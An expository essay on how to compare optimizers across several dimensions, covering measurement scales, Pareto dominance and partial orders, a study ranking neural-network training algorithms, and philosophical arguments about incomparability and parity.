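# Comparing optimizers on several dimensions: Pareto dominance, incomparability and single scores

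## Scoring an optimizer on five dimensions

An optimizer is a system that reliably moves its surroundings toward states that rank high under some goal. A chess program moves the board toward positions in which it has won. A building crew turns timber into the house on the blueprint, and rebuilds a wall if someone knocks it down. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) uses a wider definition that includes a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley and a growing tree, though a tree has no clear division between the part that optimizes and the part being optimized. Comparison is easier under the narrower definition, where the optimizer is separate from its surroundings, because we can place two optimizers in the same surroundings, one after the other, and compare the states they leave behind.

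People compare the strength of optimizers for practical reasons, such as picking a routing algorithm or deciding whether a new model can replace an old one. The comparison matters more in the debate about the dangers of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on those dangers, argued in *Optimization* (2008) that the debate requires only the notion of a powerful optimization process. A system with very little ability to steer the future toward states it ranks highly can do neither much harm nor much good, while one with great ability could do either on a global scale, whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. Arguments of this kind tend to treat power as a single quantity.

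Real systems often do not fit on such a line. One program may solve a single kind of problem better than any person but be useless at others, while another does passably on every kind. Optimizers differ in strength, breadth, planning horizon, robustness and efficiency, and an optimizer's separate scores on these five dimensions make up its *profile*. Whether profiles can be ranked, and what must be given up to rank them, depends a good deal on what kind of number each score is.

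### What each dimension measures

*Strength* is the smallness of the target that the optimizer hits. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way of putting a number on it, which needs a ranking of the possible outcomes by the optimizer's goal and a reference distribution, that is, the probability of each outcome when no optimizer is at work. Take the outcome that the optimizer achieved, add up the reference probabilities of all outcomes that rank at least as high, and take minus the base-2 logarithm of the sum:

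strength in bits = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as the one achieved)

If an optimizer reaches the second best of eight equally likely outcomes, the probabilities of the outcomes at least as good sum to 2/8, so its strength is 2 bits. A strength of 20 bits corresponds to a target with a probability of about one in a million, and each further bit halves that probability. The logarithm keeps the figures manageable, since strong optimization produces results that would be extremely unlikely by chance. For example, a trillion random shufflings of the letters in a book would come nowhere near a play as good as Shakespeare's. For an optimizer whose results vary from run to run, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) takes the average number of bits over the possible results.

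*Breadth* is the range of environments in which the optimizer works. The simplest way to measure it is to set a pass mark for each of 100 test environments and count the passes. Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) quotes the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who make breadth central when they define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Yudkowsky also separates breadth from strength, writing in the discussion under *Measuring Optimization Power* that he does not equate intelligence with some number of bits in an arbitrary domain.

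*Horizon* is how far ahead the optimizer can carry a plan, in hours. One gauge, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) point to in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, is the length of the tasks that a system performs reliably, measured by the time people typically need for them. This is better than counting machine time, which depends on the speed of the chip. On one such measure, a horizon of 8 hours means that the system succeeds half of the time on tasks that take a skilled person 8 hours.

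*Robustness* is how much interference an optimizer can take and still reach its goal. Flint breaks this into the number of dimensions along which one can disturb a system without changing its destination, and the size of the disturbance it can absorb along each. His example is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it still converges on the same answer. Most software handles such changes much less well. To get a single score, a tester can list disturbances and record the percentage of them after which the optimizer still reaches its goal.

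*Efficiency* is how much the optimizer gets done for the resources it uses. *Optimization* suggests dividing a system's power by those resources. A commenter on the post points out that if one ignores time, cost and the number of attempts, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which tries every possibility. With energy as the resource, the measure is tasks completed per kilowatt-hour (kWh).

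### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Whether a score of 40 is twice as much as a score of 20 depends on the type of scale. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the distinction between types of scale in the 1940s. As Hand's *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains, inches and centimetres are equally legitimate ways of measuring length, so Stevens argued that one should rely only on statistics whose conclusions don't depend on which unit is used. Each type of scale has its own set of permitted conversions.

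On an *ordinal* scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. For example, the Mohs scale of mineral hardness is based on a scratch test, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, so it records only which minerals scratch which. Any other increasing series of numbers would work as well as 1 to 10, and the difference in hardness between 9 and 10 need not equal the difference between 1 and 2.

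On an *interval* scale, ratios of differences have meaning too. Celsius temperature is the usual example. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 40 °C are 50, 68 and 104 °F, and the second gap is twice the first in both units. But 40 is twice 20, while 104 is only about 1.5 times 68. Whether one temperature is "twice as warm" as another therefore depends on the unit, and *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, an encyclopedia article, says that science has little use for such statements.

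A *ratio* scale, such as length or a count of objects, has a fixed zero, and only its unit can change. A plank that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres. The type of scale also determines which averages make sense. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a version of Stevens's classification in which the median requires at least an ordinal scale, the arithmetic mean at least an interval scale, and the geometric mean a ratio scale.

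Statisticians have never fully accepted Stevens's scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993), complain that it leaves the criticisms made when it was proposed unanswered and ignores decades of work in data analysis. Stevens's own table lists time under both interval and ratio scales, which makes sense because time of day has no natural zero and duration does. The table also puts counts on a ratio scale and raw scores on an ordinal one, although a raw test score is normally a count of correct answers. The same score can be on a ratio scale as a count but only on an ordinal scale as evidence of ability, because equal differences in the number of correct answers may not reflect equal differences in ability.

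### The choices behind each figure

Each of the five measures depends on a choice made before measuring, and a different choice can widen the differences between two systems or even reverse their order. This is true even though all five look like ratio scales, in that each has a zero and doubling the figure means doubling some quantity.

Scoring an optimizer's strength in bits requires choosing a reference distribution. For one fixed distribution, bits form a ratio scale, because zero bits means that no outcome would be worse, and changing the base of the logarithm only multiplies every score by a constant. The difficulty is choosing that distribution. Yudkowsky observes that people tend to judge a solution against what a person would find without effort, and give no credit for the obvious, even where a chimpanzee or a snail would find the solution very hard. Measured against random noise,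 the same solution would earn many bits. A critic in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* notes that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and says that finding the right default distribution "seems to me to be the entire problem".

Changing the reference distribution cannot reverse the order of two optimizers that face the same task under the same goal and each reach one definite outcome. Every outcome at least as good as the better result is also at least as good as the worse one, so the total probability of the first set can never exceed that of the second, whatever the distribution. A change of reference may turn 40 bits against 20 into 12 against 11, or into a tie. If the reference distribution is allowed to vary, we can therefore learn little from the scores beyond their order.

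A breadth score doesn't show which environments were tested, and even the ranking of two optimizers can depend on that choice. If 70 of the 100 environments are board games, a games engine will beat a translation program, but the translation program will win if the games are replaced with documents to translate. The pass mark also matters, since a high one favours specialists.

A robustness score likewise depends on the list of disturbances. The square-root program would score 100 per cent if the list contained only changes to the current estimate, and close to zero if it contained only random changes to the code. A single percentage also merges the number of disturbances a system withstands with their size, which Flint treats separately, so a system that withstands a hundred small disturbances can outscore one that withstands a few severe ones.

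The horizon figure depends on the required success rate, on whose working hours set the length of a task, and on when the tester inspects the result. A system that spends its first week laying groundwork may look worse than its rival on the third day and much better after a month. If the tester inspects at several moments, they must still choose how to combine the results. If the goal only ranks states, the tester cannot average over the moments and has to pick the best, the worst or one in between. Picking the best favours a system that peaks once and then collapses, while picking the worst favours a system that never does badly, even if it never achieves much.

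An efficiency score hides the mix of tasks it was measured on and which energy uses it counts. Yudkowsky remarks that the programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had to build it only once, whereas the machine had to work through every game separately. Training energy raises the same ambiguity, since one can spread it over all later tasks or leave it out. A system that takes a lot of energy to train but little to run will look much more efficient if training is left out.

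### When the order of outcomes is not enough

Strength in bits starts from a ranking of outcomes, but a ranking alone is of limited use when results are uncertain. For example, a volatile agent might achieve the best of four outcomes half the time and the third best the other half, while a steady agent achieves the second best 99 times in 100 and the worst once. The ranking alone doesn't determine which agent is the better optimizer.

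The ranking alone does not settle the comparison, because any numbers that decrease from the best outcome to the worst represent it equally well, and each agent's average score depends on which numbers one picks. Scoring in bits replaces this choice with the choice of a reference distribution, as the lower half of the table shows.

| Scores for the four outcomes, best to worst | Volatile agent, average | Steady agent, average |
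|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3.00 | 2.98 |
| 4, 3.9, 2, 1 | 3.00 | 3.87 |
| Bits, if all four outcomes are equally likely by default: 2, 1, 0.42, 0 | 1.21 | 0.99 |
| Bits, if the default probabilities are 1/16, 1/16, 3/8, 1/2: 4, 3, 1, 0 | 2.50 | 2.97 |

The agents behave identically in every row, but the leader changes from each row to the next. With mixed results, unlike with definite outcomes, changing the reference distribution can reverse the order.

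A utility function would settle the comparison between the volatile and the steady agent. It assigns each outcome a number, and the differences between these numbers measure how much better one outcome is than another. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximizing the average of such a function. The numbers lie on an interval scale, so multiplying them all by a positive constant or adding a constant to each doesn't change the comparison. But the utilities are extra information, which someone has to obtain from the agent's choices or from whoever cares about the result.

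Utilities are also hard to combine with bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues, reasonably, that reaching the second best of three outcomes should count for more when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. Yudkowsky's measure gives the same figure in both cases because it depends only on the ranking. The post tries measuring each utility relative to the worst outcome, then calculating what share of the default average comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Multiplying or shifting the utilities then no longer changes the score. But adding a terrible outcome with probability zero to the list can make the optimizer's score as low as one likes, because nearly all of the default utility then comes from avoiding an event that could never happen. The post does not find a measure that uses utilities without being affected by either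 rescaling and shifting or the addition of impossible outcomes.

One commenter there doubts that optimization needs utilities at all. The commenter argues that a ranking is enough to describe a process that moves toward higher-ranked states, such as gradient descent (the step-by-step error correction used to train neural networks) or natural selection, and that only an agent choosing between uncertain actions needs utilities. That may be right about the processes themselves, but it doesn't much help someone comparing them, who also has to choose between uncertain results and so needs some way to assign utilities.

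### Profiles in use

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use profiles of this kind for AI governance. They describe AI agents by their autonomy (how far they act without outside direction), efficacy (how much they can change their environment, and how consequential that environment is), goal complexity and generality. They rate each dimension from 0 to 5 for four systems: the Go program AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5 as a plain chatbot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools, and Waymo's self-driving cars. Both language models have since had many successors.

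| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These dimensions differ from strength, breadth, horizon, robustness and efficiency. Generality is close to breadth, and goal complexity overlaps with horizon, since the paper offers task length as a proxy for goal complexity. Autonomy and efficacy depend as much on how people have deployed a system as on its skill, and strength is not scored separately. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, therefore scores lowest or joint lowest on everything except autonomy. These low scores fit Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's aim of tracking risk, because a program confined to a game board can do little damage however well it plays.

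All the levels are ordinal. The definitions don't make the step from efficacy 1 to 2 equal to the step from 3 to 4, and adding up a row would assume that the steps are equal. Efficacy already combines two factors, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel read it off a grid that crosses the degree of an agent's influence with the kind of environment it acts in. A slight influence on the physical world scores 3, and so does a moderate influence that has to act through people. They present the grid as initial guidance and say its relative weightings may need adjusting from case to case.

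They keep the dimensions separate because each affects a different decision. High autonomy calls for continuous monitoring and a way to override the system. Efficacy affects how strict the safety requirements should be, goal complexity affects how hard it is to check that a system is doing what its operators intended, and generality affects whether rules for one sector will be enough. Waymo scores higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality, and a regulator can act on each of those facts without deciding which system is more of an agent overall. The same underlying model can move up several levels when a developer gives it new tools or a new environment, so a profile describes a system as deployed.

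### Four invented systems

Published figures for all five dimensions from the same tests are hard to find, so the four systems below and their scores are invented. In this example, one tester measured all four systems with the same reference distributions, test environments, disturbances and energy accounting. A system's strength is its average number of bits over the environments it handles.

| System | Strength (bits) | Breadth (environments out of 100) | Horizon (hours) | Robustness (% of disturbances withstood) | Efficiency (tasks per kWh) |
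|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 5 | 2 | 30 | 8 |
| B | 20 | 60 | 8 | 60 | 4 |
| C | 15 | 50 | 4 | 60 | 2 |
| D | 26 | 20 | 3 | 40 | 5 |

System A is a specialist that works in five environments. In those, it hits targets of about one in a trillion and uses little energy, but its plans run to two hours and most disturbances make it fail. System B is a generalist that works in twelve times as many environments but is far less precise, at about one in a million. System C resembles B and scores no higher on any dimension, so B dominates C. This is the only case of dominance among the four systems. System D falls between A and B in every column.

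Even the strength scores in the first column depend on how the tester counts failures. If the tester averaged strength over all 100 environments and entered zero bits wherever a system failed, A would drop from 40 bits to 2, while D would have 5.2, C 7.5 and B 12. A would go from first place to last with no change in what it can do, because the new average also reflects breadth. Changing kilowatt-hours to megajoules has a smaller effect, since it divides every efficiency figure by 3.6 and keeps their order, but it would change the totals if someone added the columns together.

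## Ranking optimizers by Pareto dominance

System B scores at least as high as system C on all five dimensions and higher on four of them. Someone who wants any mixture of strength, breadth, horizon, robustness and efficiency therefore has a reason to choose B over C and no reason to choose C over B, so we can rank B above C without choosing any weights. This relation is called *Pareto dominance*, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. X dominates Y if X is at least as good as Y on every dimension and better on at least one. Two systems are *incomparable* if their scores differ and neither dominates the other.

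The test uses only the order of the scores within each column and never compares scores across columns, so replacing a column's numbers with any others in the same order gives the same result. Switching from kilowatt-hours to megajoules, for example, would change a sum of the columns but has no effect on dominance. Dominance is therefore one of the few comparisons that ordinal ratings can support. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings from 0 to 5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools dominates both ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and Waymo's cars dominate AlphaGo. The other three pairs are incomparable, because Waymo's cars have less generality than either language model, and AlphaGo is ahead of ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy.

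Dominance depends on which dimensions the tester includes and how the tester measures them. If the tester averages strength over all 100 environments and counts failures as zero bits, B is ahead of A and D on everything except efficiency. If the tester also drops efficiency, B dominates the other three.

### A partial order

Dominance is *transitive*, which means that if X dominates Y and Y dominates Z, then X dominates Z. On every dimension, X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, so X is at least as good as Z. X is also strictly better than Z wherever it is strictly better than Y. Dominance therefore can't form a cycle, because a system in the cycle would have to dominate itself. It follows that any finite group has at least one member that no other member dominates. If we start with any system and keep moving to one that dominates it, we can never return to an earlier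 system, so we must eventually reach one that no other member dominates.

A looser test than Pareto dominance would settle more pairs but could produce cycles. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) considers a rule under which X ranks at least as high as Y if it does at least as well on two criteria out of three. In the paper's example, the profile (2, 0, 1) beats (1, 2, 0), which beats (0, 1, 2), which beats (2, 0, 1).

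An ordering is *complete* if it ranks or ties every pair of systems. Dominance is not complete but a *partial order*, which is transitive and has no cycles but may leave pairs unsettled. Among A, B, C and D, it leaves most pairs unsettled.

| Pair | First system leads on | Second system leads on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | strength, efficiency | breadth, horizon, robustness | incomparable |
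| A and C | strength, efficiency | breadth, horizon, robustness | incomparable |
| A and D | strength, efficiency | breadth, horizon, robustness | incomparable |
| B and C | strength, breadth, horizon, efficiency | nothing (robustness is tied) | B dominates C |
| B and D | breadth, horizon, robustness | strength, efficiency | incomparable |
| C and D | breadth, horizon, robustness | strength, efficiency | incomparable |

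B dominates C, and the other five pairs of optimizers are incomparable. The non-dominated set is therefore A, B and D, even though D is not the best on any dimension. Incomparability, unlike dominance, is not transitive, because B is incomparable with A, and A with C, but B dominates C.

Adding dimensions makes dominance rarer. If two systems had independent random scores with no ties, the chance that one of them led on all *k* dimensions would be 2 × (1/2)^k, which is one half for two dimensions and 1 in 16 for five. Real scores are seldom independent, so how often real systems are comparable has to be measured. But an extra dimension can never make an incomparable pair comparable, because each system still leads on at least one of the original dimensions.

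### Diagrams and sets of rankings

People usually draw a partial order as a diagram with one dot for each system. Lines run upward from each system to those that dominate it, leaving out lines that follow from others by transitivity. X dominates Y exactly when a path leads only upward from Y to X. If no such path joins two systems, their relative height on the page means nothing. For the four invented systems, the diagram has a single line, from C up to B, and A and D are unconnected.

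A single score for each system cannot carry the same information as dominance. Any score would put A above B, put B above A or make them tie, but under dominance they are incomparable. A tie cannot stand for incomparability, because A would then have the same score as both B and C, which would make B and C equal although B dominates C. A score can respect dominance in one direction, by always being larger for the dominating system. Cailloux and Destercke trace this weaker requirement to a 1962 paper by the game theorist Robert Aumann. However, someone who saw only the scores could not tell whether a gap reflects dominance or the choice of weights.

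A set of complete rankings can do the job, if we count X as above Y only where all of them put X above Y. Each column of the profile table already gives such a ranking. For the four systems the columns nearly reduce to two:

- Strength and efficiency both give the order A, D, B, C.
- Breadth and horizon both give the order B, C, D, A. Robustness gives the same order except that B and C tie.

These two orders agree that B is above C and disagree about every other pair, so together they reproduce the diagram exactly.

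The same construction works for partial orders that don't come from scores. Chebotarev and Shamis, in *From Incomplete Preferences to Ranking via Optimization*, give an example with two voters and four candidates. One voter thinks that candidates 2 and 3 are better than candidate 4 and knows nothing about candidate 1. The other thinks only that candidate 1 is better than candidate 3. The only complete rankings that contradict neither voter are 1-2-3-4, 2-1-3-4 and 1-3-2-4. All three put 1 above 4, which follows from the voters' preferences by transitivity, but they differ in where they put 2 relative to 1 and 3.

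This works for any finite partial order. If X and Y are incomparable, one can add "X above Y" without a contradiction, since a contradiction would require Y to be above X already. Settling the remaining pairs in the same way gives a complete ranking. Starting instead from "Y above X" gives a complete ranking that orders the pair the other way.

Economists do the same for uncertain results, with a set of utility functions in place of a set of rankings. In work by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok that Cailloux and Destercke review, one gamble ranks above another only when its average utility is higher under every function in the set. If the set contains every utility function that agrees with the order of the outcomes, this gives *stochastic dominance*, which one can check without any utilities. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for each outcome, it has at least as high a chance of a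 result that good or better.

For the volatile and the steady agent from the discussion of uncertain results, the chances are these:

| Chance of at least | Volatile agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| the best outcome | 0.50 | 0 |
| the second best | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| the third best | 1 | 0.99 |
| the worst | 1 | 1 |

Neither agent stochastically dominates the other, because the agent more likely to achieve a given outcome or better changes twice from the worst outcome to the best. This is why assigning different numbers to the same four outcomes gave different winners.

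### Three training algorithms on eight problems

Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, applied the dominance test to three optimizers in the narrow sense of algorithms that train a neural network by adjusting its parameters to reduce its error, or *loss*. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each adjustment from a small random sample of the training data. Momentum carries part of the earlier adjustments over into the next one. Adam does this too and also adapts the size of the adjustment to each parameter.

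The eight test problems came from DeepOBS, a benchmark suite for optimizers, and each consists of training a particular network on a particular data set. Rodemann and Blocher scored each algorithm on performance (the lowest test loss it reached in a fixed time) and speed (the time it took to reach a given test loss). If one algorithm was better on one criterion and no worse on the other, they ranked it higher. If each algorithm was better on one criterion, they recorded the pair as incomparable. This gave a partial order of the three algorithms for each problem, with five distinct orders across the eight problems.

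They then asked which of these orders was typical. They did not merge the orders into one ranking, which would be subject to Arrow's theorem on the limits of combining rankings. Instead, they used a measure of *depth*, which extends the median to more complicated data. For points on a plane, one kind of depth is the share of all triangles with data points as corners that contain a given point. Points in the middle of the cloud lie inside more of these triangles than points at the edge.

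For partial orders, groups of observed orders take the place of triangles. An order lies inside a group if it contains every relation that all the members share and only relations that at least one member has. For example, if momentum beats SGD on one problem and Adam on another, and no other pair is ranked on either problem, two further orders lie inside the group. One ranks momentum above both of the others, and the other ranks no pair at all. A group counts only if some order besides its own members lies inside it and smaller groups drawn from it don't cover every order inside it. The depth of an order, from 0 to 1, is the share of these groups that it lies inside, with more weight for groups whose members appeared on several problems.

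The deepest order, with a depth of 0.65, was a complete ranking with SGD between momentum and Adam. It seems to have been the only order that occurred more than once. If so, it covered four of the eight problems. On those problems, loss and speed gave the same order for all three pairs of optimizers, so no pair was incomparable.

The problem with the lowest depth, 0.29, was training an LSTM, an older type of network for sequences, to predict the text of *War and Peace* character by character. Plain SGD outperformed both momentum and Adam on it, which surprised Rodemann and Blocher because momentum and Adam are enhancements of SGD. They guess that this problem differs from the other seven because those all use more modern networks. They suggest that the designer of a suite meant for modern networks might remove the LSTM problem. But a low depth shows only that a problem is unusual within the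 suite, and it may be the only problem there of a kind that matters to somebody.

Eight problems and three algorithms are a small sample, and only 19 partial orders of three items exist, so some repetition was likely in any case. Rodemann and Blocher also compared 11 general-purpose optimizers, for which more than a billion partial orders are possible, on two-dimensional versions of 24 standard test functions. They left out three functions on which some optimizers had equal scores on both criteria, because a tie is different from incomparability, where each optimizer is better than the other on at least one criterion. The remaining 21 functions gave 20 distinct orders, with depths of only 0.11 to 0.21, so no order was especially typical.

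When Rodemann and Blocher used the running times in all six available dimensions as criteria, the three deepest orders agreed only that random search came last, with an optimizer called PSO just above it and two more optimizers above those. The orders did not agree on any ranking of the remaining seven. Olaf Mersmann and colleagues had earlier combined results from the same suite into one overall ranking, and Rodemann and Blocher doubt that this was reasonable. Mersmann's group had warned in 2010 that the choice of method for such a ranking is highly subjective.

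Rodemann and Blocher also applied the dominance test to results from a 2023 paper that proposed a new algorithm, DVC. The paper reported that DVC was slightly inferior to one rival on two of 13 test problems and better on all the others. Rodemann and Blocher compared the algorithms on four criteria from the paper's tables. On the most typical problem, DVC dominated four of its six rivals but not the other two. The tables confirmed that one of these two, which the paper had not mentioned as a strong rival, beat DVC on at least one criterion. On the least typical problem, DVC dominated only one rival.

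### Noisy scores

Dominance treats a lead of 0.0001 the same as a lead of 1,000. With exact scores this is an advantage, since nobody has to decide how large a difference on one scale matches a difference on another. But small errors in measured scores can change the result. For example, B and C tie at 60 on robustness. If their true robustness is the same and the tester measures it again with a little random error, C will come out ahead about half the time, and the only ordered pair among the four systems will become incomparable.

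Errors can also make one system appear to dominate another when it doesn't. Two systems that are truly equal on all five dimensions will differ slightly in any test, and the chance that one of them leads on every dimension is again 1 in 16. A finding of dominance is right only if every comparison behind it is right. If five independent comparisons each have a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only about 77 per cent.

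An obvious remedy, ignoring any difference within some margin, can make dominance intransitive. Suppose three systems have robustness scores of 60, 62 and 64 and horizons of 10, 6 and 2 hours, and we ignore differences of up to 3 points and up to 1 hour. The 10-hour system dominates the 6-hour one because its horizon is longer and its 2-point deficit in robustness is ignored. The 6-hour system dominates the 2-hour one for the same reason. But the 10-hour system doesn't dominate the 2-hour one, because its 4-point deficit exceeds the margin.

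It seems better to allow "undecided" as a third verdict alongside "dominates" and "incomparable". Two systems would then be incomparable only if each had a reliable lead on some dimension. A and B would easily qualify, since A leads by 40 bits to 20 and B by 60 environments to 5. B and C would remain undecided until the tester had better robustness figures. Rodemann and Blocher only describe the results they have. They expect statistical inference from partial orders to be difficult, since test problems are hardly a random sample of all possible problems.

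### The small-improvement argument

Dominance leaves A and B unranked, but one may still be the better optimizer overall, with the test too weak to show it, or they may be equally good. Philosophers have written a lot about such cases, mostly about careers, works of art and moral choices, and much of it also applies to optimizers.

Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, distinguishes the lack of a common unit from the lack of any ranking. Bits and hours have no common unit, yet B still ranks above C. She also insists that one thing is never simply better than another, only better in some respect. A is better than B in strength but worse in breadth, and the disputed question is how they compare as optimizers overall.

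The *small-improvement argument* aims to show that A and B are not equally good. Let A+ be a version of A with 41 bits of strength instead of 40 and the same scores otherwise. The argument has three premises:

- Neither A nor B is the better optimizer overall.
- A+ is better than A.
- A+ is not better than B.

If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ is better than A but not better than B, so A and B cannot be equally good. Since neither is better than the other, none of the three usual relations (better, worse or equally good) holds between them.

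According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at a version of this argument for preferences in 1954, and Duncan Luce presented one in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career would still not seem better than the musical one.

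How much the argument proves depends on what "better" means. If it means "dominates", all three premises are true, because one extra bit doesn't remove B's lead on breadth, horizon and robustness. The conclusion is then unsurprising, because under dominance only identical profiles are equal. If "better" means "better overall", A+ is still clearly better than A, but the other two premises are judgments. Most people would probably accept them, since it would be odd for a single bit to decide between such different systems. Someone with a fixed set of weights would have to reject one of them, because either A or B already has the higher total, or they tie and the extra bit makes A+ better than B.

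### Four explanations

Raz concluded that such options cannot be compared at all. He used this pattern as a test in his 1986 book, which Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, treat as the origin of the contemporary notion of incommensurability. Under the test, two options are incommensurate if neither is better and one of them can improve without becoming better than the other. On this view, there is no fact about which of A and B is the better optimizer overall or whether they are equal, so more tests or more thought would not settle the question.

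The main objection is Ruth Chang's *chaining argument*. Suppose someone gradually makes A worse, lowering its efficiency from 8 tasks per kilowatt-hour to 4 in tiny steps, and then its strength from 40 bits to 20, a tenth of a bit at a time. A now ties with B on these two dimensions and is behind on the rest, so B is clearly better and the two are comparable. Chang holds that a small change on a single dimension cannot make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. If so, A stays comparable with B as we reverse the steps one at a time, all the way back to the original A.

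Dominance itself violates Chang's principle, since B dominates the weakened A at 20 bits and the two are incomparable at 20.1 bits. A follower of Raz can reply that being better overall has sharp boundaries too. *Parity and Comparability* contains a similar objection, that Chang may be begging the question because the principle leaves so little room for incomparability. The chaining argument is therefore weak as a proof, but it is still hard to believe that all comparison between two optimizers becomes impossible at one particular tenth of a bit.

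Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, proposes that comparable things can be related in a fourth way besides better, worse and equal, which she calls *parity*. On her account, Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par in creativity. She thinks that philosophers have overlooked parity because they model comparisons on the real numbers, where one number is always greater than, less than or equal to another.

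We can explain the same cases without making parity a new basic relation. Wlodek Rabinowicz, for example, analyses value in terms of reasonable preferences. X is better than Y if we are rationally required to prefer X, and the two are on a par if either preference is rationally permissible. Applied to optimizers, this is close to representing a partial order by a set of rankings. If each reasonable way of balancing the five dimensions gives a complete ranking, B is better than C because every ranking places B above C, and A and B are on a par because the rankings order them differently.

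John Broome's explanation is that "better" is vague. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even after we count their hairs, because "bald" has no sharp boundary. Similarly, there may be several acceptable ways to make "better optimizer overall" precise, some of which put A ahead and others B. Under each of them, A is better than, worse than or exactly as good as B, but it is indeterminate which of these relations holds. The small-improvement argument then fails, because its premises are not definitely true.

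D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, connect this vagueness with the many ways of combining dimensions. Their example is "healthier than". Bill has excellent muscles and joints but a mediocre heart and circulation. They compare him with a long series of versions of Suzy. All of them have somewhat worse muscles and joints than Bill, and each has a slightly healthier heart than the one before. The first Suzy is not as healthy as Bill and the last one is, but no single step seems to make the difference, which is a typical sign of vagueness. They are sympathetic to the view that one of two people is always at least as healthy as the other, though it may be vague which, but their theory doesn't depend on it.

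Broome once argued that vagueness rules out incomparability. He relied on a *collapsing principle*, which says that if it is definitely false that A is better than B, but not definitely false that B is better than A, then B is definitely better than A. Luke Elson found a counterexample. Elson prefers large countries for holidays and otherwise doesn't care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better than France, but it is unsettled whether France is better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, so France must be definitely large. Applied to China and France, it also implies that France is definitely not large, which is a contradiction.

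In his chapter of the volume edited by Andersson and Herlitz, Broome accepts the counterexample, though he thinks it contrived, and turns to other evidence. If A stays fixed while B gradually improves, B seems to gain on A the whole way. This is easy to explain if "better" is vague, because each improvement puts B ahead under more sharpenings. If there were instead a middle zone in which B is definitely not better than A, worse than A or equal to it, B's standing against A would apparently stay the same throughout that zone. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive. The objection to his view is therefore that, without the collapsing principle, nothing rules out a zone of true incomparability alongside the vague cases.

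The last possibility is that a complete ranking exists but we don't know what it is. Donald Regan defended a view of this kind, and Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl support complete ranking with an argument from language in *The case for comparability*. They hold that, for any comparative expression, if "at least as F as" applies to two things at all, then one of them is at least as F as the other. If this is right, either A is at least as good an optimizer as B or B is at least as good as A. Many philosophers, especially ethicists, have rejected the principle.

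It is hard to see what knowledge about A and B could be missing. Andersson and Herlitz observe that further study and expert advice don't help in the standard examples, which is unusual for ordinary ignorance. The tester who measured A and B knows all ten scores and may still have no answer. For optimizers, Broome's explanation seems the most natural, because nobody has fixed what "the better optimizer overall" means, and we know how to make it more precise, by choosing weights. This reason is weaker for careers or lives, where it is less clear that the choice is ours to make.

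Cailloux and Destercke point out that the choice of explanation affects what we can infer. Suppose we know only that neither B nor D is better than A. If a hidden complete ranking without ties exists, A must be better than both. If incomparability is real, we can't infer this, because A may be incomparable to either one.

### Best and unbeaten

The economist Amartya Sen drew the corresponding distinction for choices. An option is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every alternative, and *maximal* if no alternative is better. The two coincide when the ranking is complete. Andersson and Herlitz give an example in which they differ. A pear is better than an orange, and an apple is incomparable with both, so no fruit is optimal, but the apple and the pear are both maximal. A, B and C are related in the same way as the apple, the pear and the orange, respectively. Adding D still leaves no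 optimal system, but A, B and D are maximal. When systems are compared by dominance, "maximal" means the same as "non-dominated".

On Sen's account, a choice is justified if the chosen option is maximal, so someone who needs an optimizer may take A, B or D, but not C. Chang disagrees because she thinks a choice needs support from some positive relation between the options. On her view, parity between two options would justify choosing either, but true incomparability would not. This seems too strict for practical purposes, since an engineer who must install one of the four systems has at least a good reason not to choose C.

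A more awkward problem arises when choices come one after another. Suppose a company runs B and is offered A in exchange. Since B isn't better than A, the exchange is permissible. A year later, when B is no longer available, the company is offered C in exchange for A, which is also permissible because A isn't better than C. The company now has C, which B dominates, although it never accepted a system worse than the one it gave up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers several replies, and Broome's is the easiest to apply here. In choosing A over B, the company also chose A over anything worse than B, so it should keep A unless it is willing to reject its earlier choice. To apply this rule, the company has to record the systems it has turned down and compare each new offer with them as well as with its current system.

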